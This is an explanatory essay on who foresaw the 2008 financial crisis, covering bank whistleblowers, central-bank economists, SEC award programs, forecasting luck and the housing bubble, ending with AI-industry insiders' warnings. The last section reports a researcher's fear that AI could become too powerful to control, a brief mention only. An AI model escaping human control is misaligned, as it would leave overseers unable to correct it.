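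Citigroup was at risk because it had promised buyers that the loans met certain standards, and buyers could return those that did not. Suppose the bank sells $1 billion of loans and 60 percent are defective. If 1 percent of the defective loans default and the bank recovers half of each debt, it loses $3 million. If 10 percent default, it loses $30 million. Bowen knew the share of defective loans, but the loss depended mostly on the default rate, and therefore on house prices.

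*Testimony of Richard M. Bowen, III* (2010), prepared for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, describes the many warnings Bowen issued from 2006 and his objections to particular mortgage pools before Citigroup bought them. CBS News reports that he also sent managers weekly messages. He emailed his most famous warning on November 3, 2007 to four executives, including Robert Rubin, a former Treasury secretary who was then one of Citigroup's most senior figures. Bowen warned of "significant but possibly unrecognized financial losses" and asked for an investigation by people outside his own group. Charles Prince resigned as chief executive the next day, so the email came far too late to change what the bank had bought, and Bowen's 2006 messages are better evidence of foresight.

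Bowen told the commission that he went from supervising 220 people to two, and that his bonus and performance rating fell. Citigroup told the commission that it had investigated his claims and revised the way it reviewed loans. Bowen's email survives, so there is no doubt that he warned the bank, but the defect rates come from his own testimony, and no court ruled on the warning or the rates.

Bowen's managers apparently knew that some of the loans they were buying were of poor quality. New Economic Perspectives' *How FCIC Spurned Its One Chance at Greatness* (2015) quotes his account of a decision to "hold our nose" and buy loans with unverified incomes to stay in business. But another part of the bank had created the senior CDO tranches that caused Citigroup's largest losses, so Citigroup would still have held them even if it had acted on everything Bowen wrote.

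Fleischmann, a lawyer, helped check pools of loans before JPMorgan bought them. In late 2006 her group reviewed about $900 million of loans from a lender called GreenPoint. Some were seven or eight months old, although banks usually packaged new loans into bonds within two or three months, according to *Meet the woman JPMorgan Chase paid one of the largest fines*, a magazine article based on her account. Such a delay could mean other buyers had already rejected the loans, as happened with Fremont's loans.

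GreenPoint's own staff had complained too. The Center for Public Integrity reports that an underwriter named Steinmetz said pressure to approve loans had forced her to resign in June 2006, and that she later sued under a whistleblower law. JPMorgan's reviewers, who looked at GreenPoint's loans a few months later, had no easy way to learn of a complaint like hers.

In early 2007 Fleischmann set out her objections in a letter to William Buell, a managing director. By her account, the office had recently adopted a "no e-mail" policy. Wall Street on Parade's *JPMorgan's $9 Billion Witness Puts Government Testimony by Her Boss into Question* (2014) reports that the bank then bought the pool of loans and sold many of them to investors as securities.

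Her account has the strongest support of the four. When JPMorgan settled with the Justice Department for $13 billion in November 2013, it acknowledged a statement of facts about an unnamed employee whose story matches hers. According to the statement, the employee told managers that the loans were too poor to buy or securitize, and put her concerns in a letter after the bank had bought them. The bank could still have kept the loans out of its bonds, but it securitized many of them and did not tell investors.

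Kolchinsky's warning was narrower and more successful. For most of 2007 he was the managing director in charge of rating CDOs backed by subprime bonds, as he explains in *Statement and Testimony by Eric Kolchinsky* (2010). That September he learned that colleagues were about to downgrade many subprime bonds from 2006. His group was still using the old ratings of those bonds to rate new CDOs, so it would soon be assigning AAA ratings based on grades Moody's no longer believed. Kolchinsky thought this would be securities fraud.

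He later testified that his manager declined to act, so he went to someone more senior. Within weeks, Moody's announced that it would lower the bond ratings it used in new CDOs. About a month after that, he lost his post. He had asked for one correction, could name the law the company was about to break, and was senior enough to go over his manager's head. The correction also cost Moody's little by then, because the market for new CDOs had almost closed, and it did nothing for investors who had already bought CDOs.

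Moody's suspended Kolchinsky in 2009 after he warned its compliance department about another possible violation, which the company disputed. That September, he told a House committee that he still believed Moody's was a good company (*Testimony of Eric Kolchinsky*). He blamed the wider system, telling a Senate subcommittee that the crisis came mainly from badly aligned incentives, from the mortgage broker to the CDO banker (*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*).

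According to *Closing Statement* (Towns, 2009), the chairman's summary of the House hearing, two former senior Moody's employees said the company discouraged people from putting things in writing. That practice and JPMorgan's email policy make the surviving record an unreliable guide to how many people objected, because someone who raised a concern in a manager's office in 2006 and then dropped it left nothing for investigators to find.

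### Complaints to the government

Foster led investigations into fraud at Countrywide. She said that senior executives covered up the fraud and that employees who reported forged documents and false data suffered for doing so. Her account would help explain why the lender forwarded only a fraction of its thousands of internal fraud referrals. Bank of America bought Countrywide in 2008 and fired her that year.

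She complained to the US Labor Department under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects employees of public companies who report suspected fraud. In September 2011 the department found that the bank had broken the law by firing her, and ordered it to reinstate her and pay about $930,000 in back wages, interest, damages and legal fees. The department also concluded that her investigations had "revealed widespread and pervasive wire, mail and bank fraud," the Center for Public Integrity reports. That conclusion supports part of what she had said about Countrywide.

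The Department of Labor told Bank of America to rehire Foster, a Countrywide whistle-blower fired in 2008. The bank said it had dismissed her over complaints about her management style, according to ABA Journal's *DOL Tells Bank of America to Rehire Countrywide Whistle-Blower Fired in 2008*. It challenged the ruling and asked for a hearing, Common Dreams (2011) reports. The department's investigation covered retaliation against Foster, not fraud by Countrywide executives. In 2012 she was still complaining that no executive had been charged or imprisoned.

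Bowen had a similar experience with the inquiry commission. It gave him a public hearing but asked him to shorten his written testimony, and he cut ten pages, a third of its length, according to New Economic Perspectives. In a February 2011 resolution, which Bowen reproduces on his website, the commissioners authorized their chairman to send a memorandum and exhibits to the attorney general for possible action. By then the loans he had objected to were nearly five years old.

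Going to the government brought these four compensation or vindication years later, but it did not stop any of the lending they had complained about. Telling a manager could work much faster, as it did for Kolchinsky, but it left the decision to the people with the most to lose from agreeing.

### Public warnings from Rajan, White and Borio

In August 2005, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented the paper *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?* at the Federal Reserve's annual conference in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. That year's conference celebrated Alan Greenspan, who was about to retire as the Fed's chairman. Rajan argued that modern finance had given investment managers new reasons to take risks that rarely go wrong but are disastrous when they do.

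Suppose a manager sells insurance against a rare event. It adds 2 percent to the fund's return in a normal year and costs 50 percent in a bad one, and each year has a 5 percent chance of being bad. The average effect is

0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.6 percent a year

The insurance loses money for investors on average, yet the manager has a 60 percent chance of going a decade without a bad year. During that time the fund beats more careful rivals, which puts pressure on them to do the same. Rajan suggested making managers leave part of their pay for some years in the funds they ran, so they would share in later losses.

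Rajan also questioned the common view that banks had become safer because they could sell their loans. He argued that banks kept some of the most complicated risks and might stop lending to each other if they became unsure of the size of one another's losses. This is close to what happened in 2007 and 2008. But his forecast was conditional, and he called the probability of a catastrophic meltdown small. He did not give a date or single out American subprime loans as the likely cause.

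The audience was mostly hostile. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the paper's premise "largely misguided," and Donald Kohn, a Fed governor, defended Greenspan's more favorable view of financial innovation. The economist Alan Blinder was among the few who spoke up for Rajan. The criticism did little harm to Rajan's career, and he later ran India's central bank.

William White headed the economics department at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks. In 2003, he and his colleague Claudio Borio told the Jackson Hole conference that low inflation did not guarantee a stable financial system, because debt and asset prices could rise to dangerous levels while consumer prices stayed steady. They argued that central banks should therefore sometimes raise interest rates during a credit boom even when inflation is low.

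Borio had already looked for a way to measure the danger in a 2002 study with Philip Lowe. They examined banking crises in 34 countries since 1960, using only data available at the time. They compared private debt, as a share of national income, with its past trend. If the trend pointed to 100 percent and the actual figure was 106, the gap was 6 points. They calculated a similar gap for asset prices and found that a crisis became much more likely when both gaps were large. Either gap alone was a weaker sign, since debt also grows as a country's banking system develops, and falling asset prices do less damage when owners have borrowed little.

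An indicator like this can show that a country is vulnerable over the next few years, but not which banks will fail or which loans will start the trouble, and White and Borio did not claim to know. Greenspan replied to arguments like theirs that central banks cannot reliably recognize a bubble, and that raising rates enough to stop one would damage the rest of the economy. This was a serious objection, because a central bank that raised rates in 2003 would certainly have caused job losses to avoid a crisis that might never have come.

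The bank's economists repeated the warning in its June 2007 annual report, noting that almost nobody had foreseen the Great Depression. Rajan, White and Borio were paid to give opinions about risk, as was Tom Zimmerman, who published his loss forecasts for UBS. They accused nobody of breaking the law, which is probably the main reason they suffered so much less for speaking in public than Foster or Bowen did for speaking in private.

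### Who exposes corporate fraud

Four famous cases are a poor guide to what usually happens, since journalists and investigators chose them partly because they were dramatic. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) traces who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Most of the cases came from shareholder lawsuits, and the sample leaves out those that courts dismissed or companies settled for small sums.

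Employees revealed 19 percent of the frauds that came to light, industry regulators 16 percent, journalists and auditors 14 percent each, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) only 6 percent, according to a 2007 draft by Dyck and colleagues. The version published in 2010 puts the employees' share at 17 percent. Employees therefore matter a great deal in exposing fraud, but many more of them must have known about these frauds than spoke up.

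Employees had good reason to hesitate before speaking up. In 82 percent of the cases where the employee was named, that person reported being fired, resigning under pressure or losing important responsibilities. Bowen, Foster and Kolchinsky are therefore typical. The figure relies on the employees' own accounts and leaves out those who stayed anonymous, who presumably suffered less.

Money seems to encourage employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. Such suits are common in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41 percent of the frauds in that industry, compared with 14 percent elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap. But Dyck and colleagues found that reputation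 gave most people little reason to expose fraud, except journalists with a big story. They also found no sign that rewards increased frivolous suits.

*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), by the same three economists, estimates how much fraud goes undetected. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to hire new auditors, who examined the books with unusual suspicion. More fraud than usual came to light at these companies, and the economists used the difference to estimate that only about a third of corporate fraud is normally detected. Their 2009 sample therefore covers only a minority of frauds, and employees may have known about the undetected ones more or less often.

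Rewards may also prevent fraud before anyone has to report it. Heemin Lee of Baruch College compared companies exposed to state versions of the False Claims Act with others, and found that such laws can help deter fraud, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?*

### What the Dodd-Frank Act changed

In July 2010 Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, its main response to the crisis, which extended whistleblower rewards to cover securities fraud in general. The SEC must now pay people who voluntarily provide original information that leads to a successful case with penalties of more than $1 million. They receive 10 to 30 percent of the money collected, paid from a fund financed by lawbreakers' penalties. Tipsters can remain anonymous by using a lawyer.

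SEC whistleblower awards have varied widely. They fell from about $600 million in fiscal 2023 to $255 million in fiscal 2024, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026), an article from a law firm that represents whistleblowers. Fiscal years end on September 30.

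| Fiscal year | Total awards | Number of awards | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The SEC received about 27,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal 2025, about 12,000 of them from just two people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Excluding those two people's tips, the year's awards averaged roughly $4,000 per tip. The junior analyst in the previous section's example needed an expected reward of at least $28,500 to speak up, so an average tip would not be worth the risk. But someone with good documents has much better odds than the average tipster. At the 2025 average award of $1.25 million, the analyst would need only a 2.3 percent chance of receiving one.

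Applying for an award does not guarantee receiving one either. In fiscal 2025 the SEC paid 48 people and refused 275, so about one in seven received an award. It can refuse people who come forward only after investigators have contacted them, or whose information its staff never used. It also reduced eight awards because the person had waited too long and four because the person had taken part in the misconduct or profited from it. Bowen complained internally for more than a year, which might have helped or hurt him under these rules, because the SEC can raise an award for using a company's own reporting system and lower it for unreasonable delay.

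Future whistleblower awards may shrink, because they depend on penalties. The SEC obtained orders for about $2.7 billion in fiscal 2025, excluding one long-running fraud case and amounts already covered by other proceedings, according to Orrick (2026). For fiscal 2026, the SEC (2026) reported $1.095 billion, including $235 million that another case had covered. Awards usually come years after a tip, so the higher payments in 2026 mostly reward people who came forward under earlier leadership.

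Dodd-Frank created a second whistleblower program at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures and many swaps. In September 2026, the CFTC also announced awards of more than $158 million, shared among 15 whistleblowers (Fuson 2026, *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million*). Since 2025, the CFTC has been moving its rules closer to the SEC's. Newsroom America reports that it approved a presumption that smaller awards should be set at the full 30 percent, similar to one the SEC has had since December 2020.

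In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled in *Digital Realty v. Somers* that Dodd-Frank's protection against retaliation covers only people who have reported to the SEC. According to the National Law Review, someone who tells only a manager does not get the act's double back pay, six-year window to sue or direct access to court. Bowen, Fleischmann, Foster and Kolchinsky all went to people inside their firms first, so the act would not have protected them at that stage. They would have had to rely on Sarbanes-Oxley, as Foster did.

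Senators Chuck Grassley and Elizabeth Warren introduced the *SEC Whistleblower Reform Act of 2025* on March 26, 2025. The bill would extend protection to employees who report a violation to a direct superior, according to Grassley's office. The Senate referred it to its banking committee.

### Why a correct opinion earns no award

The SEC's program pays for "specific, timely and credible information" about possible violations of securities law, as the agency puts it in *Whistleblower Actions During Government Shutdown*. Fleischmann's letter could have qualified if the program had existed in 2007, because she could show that the bank was putting loans into bonds against its own reviewers' advice without telling the buyers. A Lehman analyst who thought the chance of a meltdown was 50 percent instead of 5 would have had no violation to report, because selling an overpriced bond is legal if the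 seller describes it honestly.

The award is a share of a penalty, so there is no award without a violation. The rules accept a person's own analysis as original information, so an outsider can earn an award by finding signs of fraud in public filings. Michael Burry read such filings closely, but he mostly found that lenders were openly making loans that depended on rising house prices.

It would also be difficult to pay for forecasts fairly. Investigators can check immediately whether a pay stub was forged, but they have to wait to learn whether a forecast was right. Suppose 1,000 people predict a crash every year and a crash comes in the tenth year. A program that rewarded correct predictions would then owe money to all 1,000, even though each had been wrong nine times. People who are confident in a forecast can already try to profit from it in the market, although Burry's troubles with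 his investors show how hard that can be.

Evidence of fraud can still help correct prices indirectly. If an employee had reported the false entries in the loan data in 2005, buyers might have demanded lower prices and lenders might have had to turn away more borrowers. But the report would have had to become public quickly, and investigations are slow. JPMorgan's settlement came almost seven years after Fleischmann's group reviewed the GreenPoint loans.

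## How much of the foresight was luck or hindsight

A reputation for having foreseen 2008 can go to lucky guessers as well as to people who understood the market. Thousands of economists, fund managers and commentators publish opinions on the economy every year, and some of them will have predicted any crash that comes, whether or not they knew why.

### How many prophets chance can produce

Suppose 1,000 forecasters make predictions at random, each with a 5 percent chance of predicting a crash in any given year. When a crash comes, about 50 of them will have predicted it for that year. The public also tends to credit people who warned a year or two early. Over three years, each forecaster has a 14 percent chance of giving at least one warning, so about 143 would appear to have foreseen the crash.

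Now suppose that 20 of the 1,000 understand the market, and that each has a 60 percent chance of giving a warning in the year before a crash. After the crash, about 12 forecasters who understood the market and 49 who didn't will seem vindicated. A forecaster who called the crash therefore has a 20 percent chance of having understood the market. That is ten times the chance for a forecaster picked at random, but luck is still the more likely explanation.

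How seriously to take the same person's next warning depends on how often that person warns when nothing happens. Bayes' rule gives the chance of a crash after a warning as

*P* = *ch* / (*ch* + (1 − *c*)*f*)

Here *c* is the chance of a crash before accounting for any warning, *h* is the chance that the forecaster warns in a year before a crash, and *f* is the chance of a warning in any other year. The table uses 5 percent for *c* and 60 percent for *h*.

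| Chance of a warning in a quiet year | False alarms in 19 quiet years | Chance of a crash after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | about 11 | 5 percent |
| 30 percent | about 6 | 10 percent |
| 10 percent | about 2 | 24 percent |
| 2 percent | fewer than 1 | 61 percent |

The forecaster in the top row predicts most crashes, but the warnings are useless because they come just as often in quiet years. Even a fairly unreliable warning can justify a cheap bet, though. Greg Lippmann's bet against BBB mortgage bonds needed only about a one-in-eight chance of success to break even. If a crash was sure to wipe out the bonds, a warning from someone with two false alarms in 19 years would have been enough to justify the bet.

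After a crash, journalists look for people who predicted it and seldom count those people's false alarms. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) used a simulation to show how badly this can mislead. They generated 10,000 outcomes, each made up of a part that a well-informed forecaster could know beforehand and a larger part that nobody could. One forecaster predicted the knowable part, and another always predicted the average. A third, the "extremist," knew as much as the first but added 2.5 standard deviations to every forecast.

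| Forecaster | Average error, all outcomes | Average error, highest 5 percent of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Well informed | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Always predicts the average | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 2.51 | 1.16 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall, but looks like the best to anyone who checks only after a disaster. A fairer test gathers every prediction of disaster and counts how many came true.

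### Studies of forecasters' records

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, two business school professors, looked for the same pattern among real economists in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010). They used surveys from July 2002 to July 2005 in which the *Wall Street Journal* asked about 50 economists to forecast figures such as inflation and interest rates. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20 percent above or below the average forecast, according to FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011).

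Denrell (2013) found in *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* that economists who were better at calling extreme outcomes had worse records overall. The one with the most correct extreme calls, six, missed by an average of 41.5 percent, compared with 17.4 percent for the others. In the last survey period, Sung Won Sohn correctly forecast high inflation and came closest to the actual outcome, after ranking 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the previous two periods. He credited a visit to a California jeans maker that could not keep up with demand for its $250 jeans.

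Fang argues in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that people who overreact to evidence are more likely to make bold calls. Suppose a housing indicator points to a 30 percent fall in prices, but half of what it picks up is noise. A careful forecaster would predict a 15 percent fall, while one who ignores the noise would predict 30. If prices do fall 30 percent, the careless forecaster will look brilliant.

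A critic on Daily Speculations, a blog about markets, objects that three years of data is too little and that the measure almost guarantees the result, because forecasters who often stray far from the average will usually have larger errors. That is a fair objection to treating the correlation as a discovery, but it also explains why a few correct bold forecasts are poor evidence of skill. A more serious limitation is the study's low threshold for an "extreme" outcome. If the average forecast for inflation was 2 percent, an outcome of 2.4 percent qualified. No financial crisis occurred in those three years, so the study can't show whether anyone can foresee one.

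Staying close to the consensus isn't proof of skill either. Wall Street's stock strategists had not predicted a down year since the start of the century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2018 was a year to forget for stock strategists* (2018), so they failed to predict the declines in both 2008 and 2018. For 2018, they expected a gain of 8 percent, and the market fell 6 percent.

Specialist knowledge may not help much with broad forecasts. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics and found the predictions no more accurate than chance. The more specialized experts did worse, according to the Journal of Accountancy. This fits the mortgage analysts' failure to predict house prices, though not their success in estimating how a given fall in prices would affect a pool of loans.

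### Whether steep price rises predict crashes

Prices can also serve as a warning, and they leave a complete record of false alarms. The Nobel-winning economist Eugene Fama argues that nobody has found a reliable way to identify bubbles in advance. Greenwood, Shleifer and You tested this in *Bubbles for Fama* (2018), using US stock returns from 1926 to 2014. They looked for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They counted a crash if the shares then fell 40 percent from any point in the following two years. The table also gives their results for smaller and larger rises.

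| Minimum rise over two years | Cases | Share that crashed | Average return over the next two years, minus the market's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 168 | 20 percent | 3 points |
| 75 percent | 77 | 36 percent | 1 point |
| 100 percent | 40 | 53 percent | zero |
| 125 percent | 21 | 76 percent | −14 points |
| 150 percent | 15 | 80 percent | −10 points |

An industry picked at random had a 14 percent chance of crashing within two years. A doubling in price raised the odds of a crash about sevenfold, to roughly even. That makes a doubling as informative as a forecaster who warns seven times as often before crashes as in quiet years. But Fama was right that the average investor who bought after a doubling did no worse than the market. The 19 industries that did not crash gained another 46 percent on average, and many of those that crashed rose further first.

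On average, the 21 that did crash peaked six months after their shares had doubled, at a price 30 percent higher. Software companies met the test in March 1999 and rose another 59 percent over 11 months. An investor who bet against them in March would have been right about the crash but might have run out of money before it came.

Construction companies met the test in October 2003. Their shares rose 68 percent over the next two years, so Greenwood and colleagues count them as a case without a crash. Homebuilders' shares did collapse later, but someone who had bet against them in 2003 would have needed enough money to hold the bet through those two years.

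Many of the cases belong to the same few booms, so they are weaker evidence than the same number of independent cases would be. Several, for example, are technology industries from the late 1990s. But results from other countries are similar. Half of 107 industries crashed after a comparable rise, compared with a usual rate of 24 percent. Greenwood and colleagues also found that crashes were more likely when share prices had become more volatile, companies had issued many new shares, the rise had accelerated, or younger companies had gained the most.

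None of this would have identified the housing boom from house prices alone. National prices rose nearly 80 percent after inflation from 1997 to 2006, but they never came close to doubling within two years.

### What the prophets predicted next

Some of the people known for foreseeing 2008 have made many public forecasts since. They include Michael Burry and John Paulson, who bet on the collapse. Dean Baker, an economist in Washington, warned of a housing bubble in August 2002. Nouriel Roubini, an economist at New York University, told an audience at the International Monetary Fund in 2006 that a housing collapse would spread through the financial system. Meredith Whitney, a bank analyst, warned in October 2007 that Citigroup would have to cut its dividend. Gary Shilling, an economic consultant, also warned about housing.

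| Forecaster | Later call | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Roubini | October 2010: a 40 percent chance of a second US recession | The next recession began in 2020 |
| Roubini | July 2022: a severe US recession | No recession in 2022 or 2023 |
| Shilling | October 2010: house prices to fall 20 percent in 2011 | They fell about 4 percent |
| Whitney | December 2010: at least 50 sizable municipal defaults, worth hundreds of billions of dollars | Nothing close to this happened |
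| Paulson | September 2010: people should buy homes | Prices fell until early 2012, then rose for years |
| Paulson | 2011: large bets on US banks and an economic recovery | One of his main funds lost about half its value |
| Baker | 2021: the rise in inflation would be temporary | Inflation reached 9.1 percent in June 2022 and was down to 3 percent a year later |
| Burry | February 2021: inflation was coming | Correct |
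| Burry | January 31, 2023: "Sell" | US stocks rose about 17 percent by the end of the year; he admitted in March that he had been wrong |

These are mostly bad calls, but they are also among the most famous, since bold forecasts get the most attention. A complete record would include many duller predictions. Roubini's 40 percent was not clearly wrong, because something with a 40 percent chance fails to happen more often than not. FT Alphaville treats that number as a shrewd choice, because the forecaster can claim credit if the event happens and point to the other 60 percent if it doesn't.

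Later mistakes do not prove that the original call was luck either. Burry spent months reading loan documents before he bet against mortgages, but when he later told people to sell, he gave no reasons. His skill may not have extended much beyond the kind of work he did in 2005. Steve Eisman's record is a better test because he applied his knowledge of subprime lending to another industry. In May 2010 he argued that for-profit colleges were enrolling students who would be unable to repay their government loans. Two of the largest, Corinthian and ITT, later went bankrupt. But he also bet against Canadian banks in 2019, and they came through without a crisis.

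A forecast can also be useful when it is wrong. FT Alphaville defends Roubini's 2006 speech by arguing that its account of how housing losses could spread would have been worth hearing even if the recession had been mild. Such usefulness is a good reason to read forecasters' arguments but not to trust their next conclusion.

### What they were right about

"Foreseeing 2008" can refer to at least four different events, and few people predicted all of them.

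| Event | People who saw it coming | What they missed or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in house prices | Baker, Burry, Paulson | Baker was almost four years early |
| Mortgage defaults | Zimmerman, Burry | Zimmerman's loss forecasts were too low |
| Losses on risky mortgage bonds | Lippmann, Burry, Paulson, Eisman | Lippmann thought slower price growth would be enough |
| Banking panic | Roubini, and Rajan and Burry in part | Rajan thought a meltdown unlikely; Burry expected a run on AIG if its rating fell |

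The distinction between bond losses and panic matters because most top-rated mortgage bonds eventually paid. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, by Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig, examines private mortgage bonds. By December 2013, AAA-rated subprime bonds had lost an average of only 0.42 percent of their principal, according to a passage quoted on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog in *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018). Oddly, AAA bonds backed by prime loans had lost more, at 2.2 percent, probably because banks had given the subprime bonds much thicker cushions against losses.

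Predictions in 2007 that AAA subprime bonds would default were mostly wrong, but people who bet that prices would fall were right, because frightened investors sold for far less than the bonds eventually paid out.

Ospina and Uhlig do not deny that even 0.42 percent could be a large loss for an AAA bond. Their figure excludes CDOs, whose AAA ratings failed on a huge scale. It also reflects the government's bank rescues and the Federal Reserve's interest rate cuts, which probably reduced defaults.

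Even safe bonds were dangerous to own with borrowed money. The most indebted investment banks could not survive a fall of more than 2.5 percent in the value of their assets. An eventual loss of 0.42 percent would not have ruined them, but a 3 percent fall in the bonds' market price could have, because their lenders might not wait several years to find out what the bonds would pay. Foreseeing the panic required knowing who had borrowed against the bonds as well as which mortgage borrowers would default.

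### Was the boom a bubble?

Chodorow-Reich, Guren and McQuade (2022) argue in *The 2000s Housing Cycle With 2020 Hindsight* that part of the boom had a sound basis. Between 2006 and 2012, national house prices lost more than two-thirds of their boom gains after inflation, but they then rose steadily until 2019 and recovered much of the loss. The places with the biggest booms also had the biggest busts and the strongest recoveries. Each extra percentage point of price growth in a ZIP code during the boom went with an extra 0.81 points of growth over the whole period from 1997 to 2019.

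The economists attribute these differences to conditions that make a city more expensive in the long run, such as climate, job growth, a shortage of land and graduates moving into city centers. The measures they chose account for nearly 60 percent of the variation in price growth between cities from 1997 to 2019.

They then built a model in which one real improvement produces the whole cycle. The value of living in a city starts to grow faster, and buyers notice but overreact. In the fastest-growing quarter of cities, the true growth rate rises from 1.5 to about 5 percent a year, while buyers come to expect more than 9 percent. As buyers correct their beliefs, prices begin to fall. Some owners then owe more than their homes are worth, and those who lose their income can neither pay nor sell. Foreclosures put more houses on the market, which lowers prices further and causes more foreclosures.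 Prices recover once foreclosures slow, because the original improvement was real.

In the model, prices in these cities fall 45 percent after inflation, close to the actual 41 percent. Without foreclosures, they would fall only 14 percent. A forecaster in 2006 who correctly judged that buyers were too optimistic but didn't allow for foreclosures could therefore have expected a much smaller crash.

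Readers have drawn opposite conclusions from the research by Chodorow-Reich and colleagues. Marginal Revolution's *In other words, it wasn't much of a real estate bubble* (2021) argues that the real mistake was a "negative bubble" around 2008 and 2009, when panic pushed prices too low. NPR (2021) reported that the economists had found evidence of a real bubble. The economists write that their focus on long-run causes "does not imply that there was no 'housing bubble.'"

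NPR's reading is more convincing. A bubble depends on buyers expecting prices to keep rising, and it ends in a sharp fall. The model includes both, so it describes a bubble even though there was a sound reason for some of the increase. In 2019, inflation-adjusted prices were still somewhat below their 2006 peak, so after 13 years people who bought at the top had not recovered their money in real terms.

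The model also fails to explain most of the bust in the slowest-growing quarter of cities, where prices fell about 26 percent but the model produces a fall of only 2 percent. The economists suggest that national lenders may have spread the bust by tightening credit everywhere. If so, prices in those cities fell largely because of losses elsewhere.

The recovery in house prices makes the optimists of 2005 look somewhat better. Himmelberg, Mayer and Sinai, who found "little evidence of a housing bubble," were partly right about long-run values, although that did not help investors whose bonds failed in 2008. The recovery also weakens Paulson's reasoning. He expected prices to return to their old trend, and they did fall steeply, but a simple return to trend does not explain why they rebounded most in the places that had boomed.

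Hindsight makes the pessimists' case look stronger than it did at the time. Gerardi, Foote and Willen reviewed what economists had written before the crash and found little evidence there that a severe fall was inevitable.

### How to tell insight from luck

It helps when forecasters explain how a crash will happen, because others can check parts of the explanation beforehand. Burry said lenders would withdraw their easiest loans once prices stalled, and Lippmann said defaults would rise first where price growth was slowest. Suppose each forecaster's explanation implies three such developments, and forecasters with real insight get each one right 90 percent of the time, while guessers get each one right half the time. In the earlier example, about nine of the 12 insightful forecasters and six of the 49 lucky ones would get all three right. The chance that a successful forecaster has real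 insight would then rise from 20 percent to 59 percent for those who got all three right.

Burry's bet was right even though his explanation was partly wrong. He put too much weight on the expiry of introductory loan rates, so he deserves more credit for seeing that the loans depended on rising house prices than for his account of how they would fail.

A forecast that names a date is less likely to be right by luck. A random forecaster in the example has a 14 percent chance of being right about a crash within three years of a warning, but only a 5 percent chance for a crash in a single named year. However, even people who understand the problem find it hard to get the date right. Baker's 2002 warning deserves credit for its reasoning, but anyone who acted on it immediately missed almost four more years of rising prices.

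A forecast also has to be measurable. Anyone can compare Lehman's loss estimate for its meltdown scenario with what such loans later lost. Rajan's warning about bankers' pay was thoughtful and largely borne out, but it contained no number or date to check. Probabilities can only be checked across many forecasts. If a forecaster gives 40 percent odds on 50 different events, about 20 of them should happen.

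People who risk their own money or career on a forecast probably believe it. Baker sold his Washington apartment in 2004 and rented instead, and Burry nearly lost his fund. But taking such a risk doesn't make a forecast more accurate, since Richard Fuld held Lehman shares worth hundreds of millions of dollars before the firm failed.

A full record of someone's other predictions, including the forgotten ones, is the hardest evidence to find. Tom Zimmerman of UBS came closer to providing one than most of the people famous for predicting the collapse. He had no known bet of his own, but he published lists of the bonds he expected to fail, and investors could check each prediction against the payments the bond later made.

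## Whether people in the AI industry are in a similar position

In August 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, told reporters that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the rival company that makes the Claude models, and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives," which was also an insider's warning, but about danger to people rather than about prices, as Altman's was.

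Coxon was afraid that AI would become too powerful to control. If he is right, the technology works very well, so his warning is not evidence that AI companies are overpriced. In the mortgage business, warnings about harm and warnings about overpricing usually went together, because a loan likely to ruin the borrower was also likely to lose money for the bondholder. An AI system might be dangerous yet very profitable for years, or safe and never profitable.

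### What executives and investors say about prices

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board and runs an AI company called Sierra, told The Verge in September 2025 that AI was in a bubble but would still transform the economy. Altman held a similar view. Neither gave a date or a number, so their remarks are hard to judge as forecasts. Anyone who sold AI shares after hearing them missed a year of growth in the business.

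Altman was more specific on November 16, 2026, in remarks reported in the Korean news article *샘 올트먼 "젠슨 황은 내 영웅…영웅도 결점은 있어"* (박, 2026). He said that when there was only one important supplier of AI chips, it could ask companies like OpenAI how much they would need. Now, he said, there are many suppliers, and a good number of them expect OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others to buy most of what they make. Suppose the big AI companies will buy $100 billion of chips and three suppliers each plan to sell them $60 billion. The suppliers are then building for $180 billion of demand, $80 billion more than exists. Altman sees the orders from the buyer's side, so this is something an insider would know before investors did. He added that real demand was solid.

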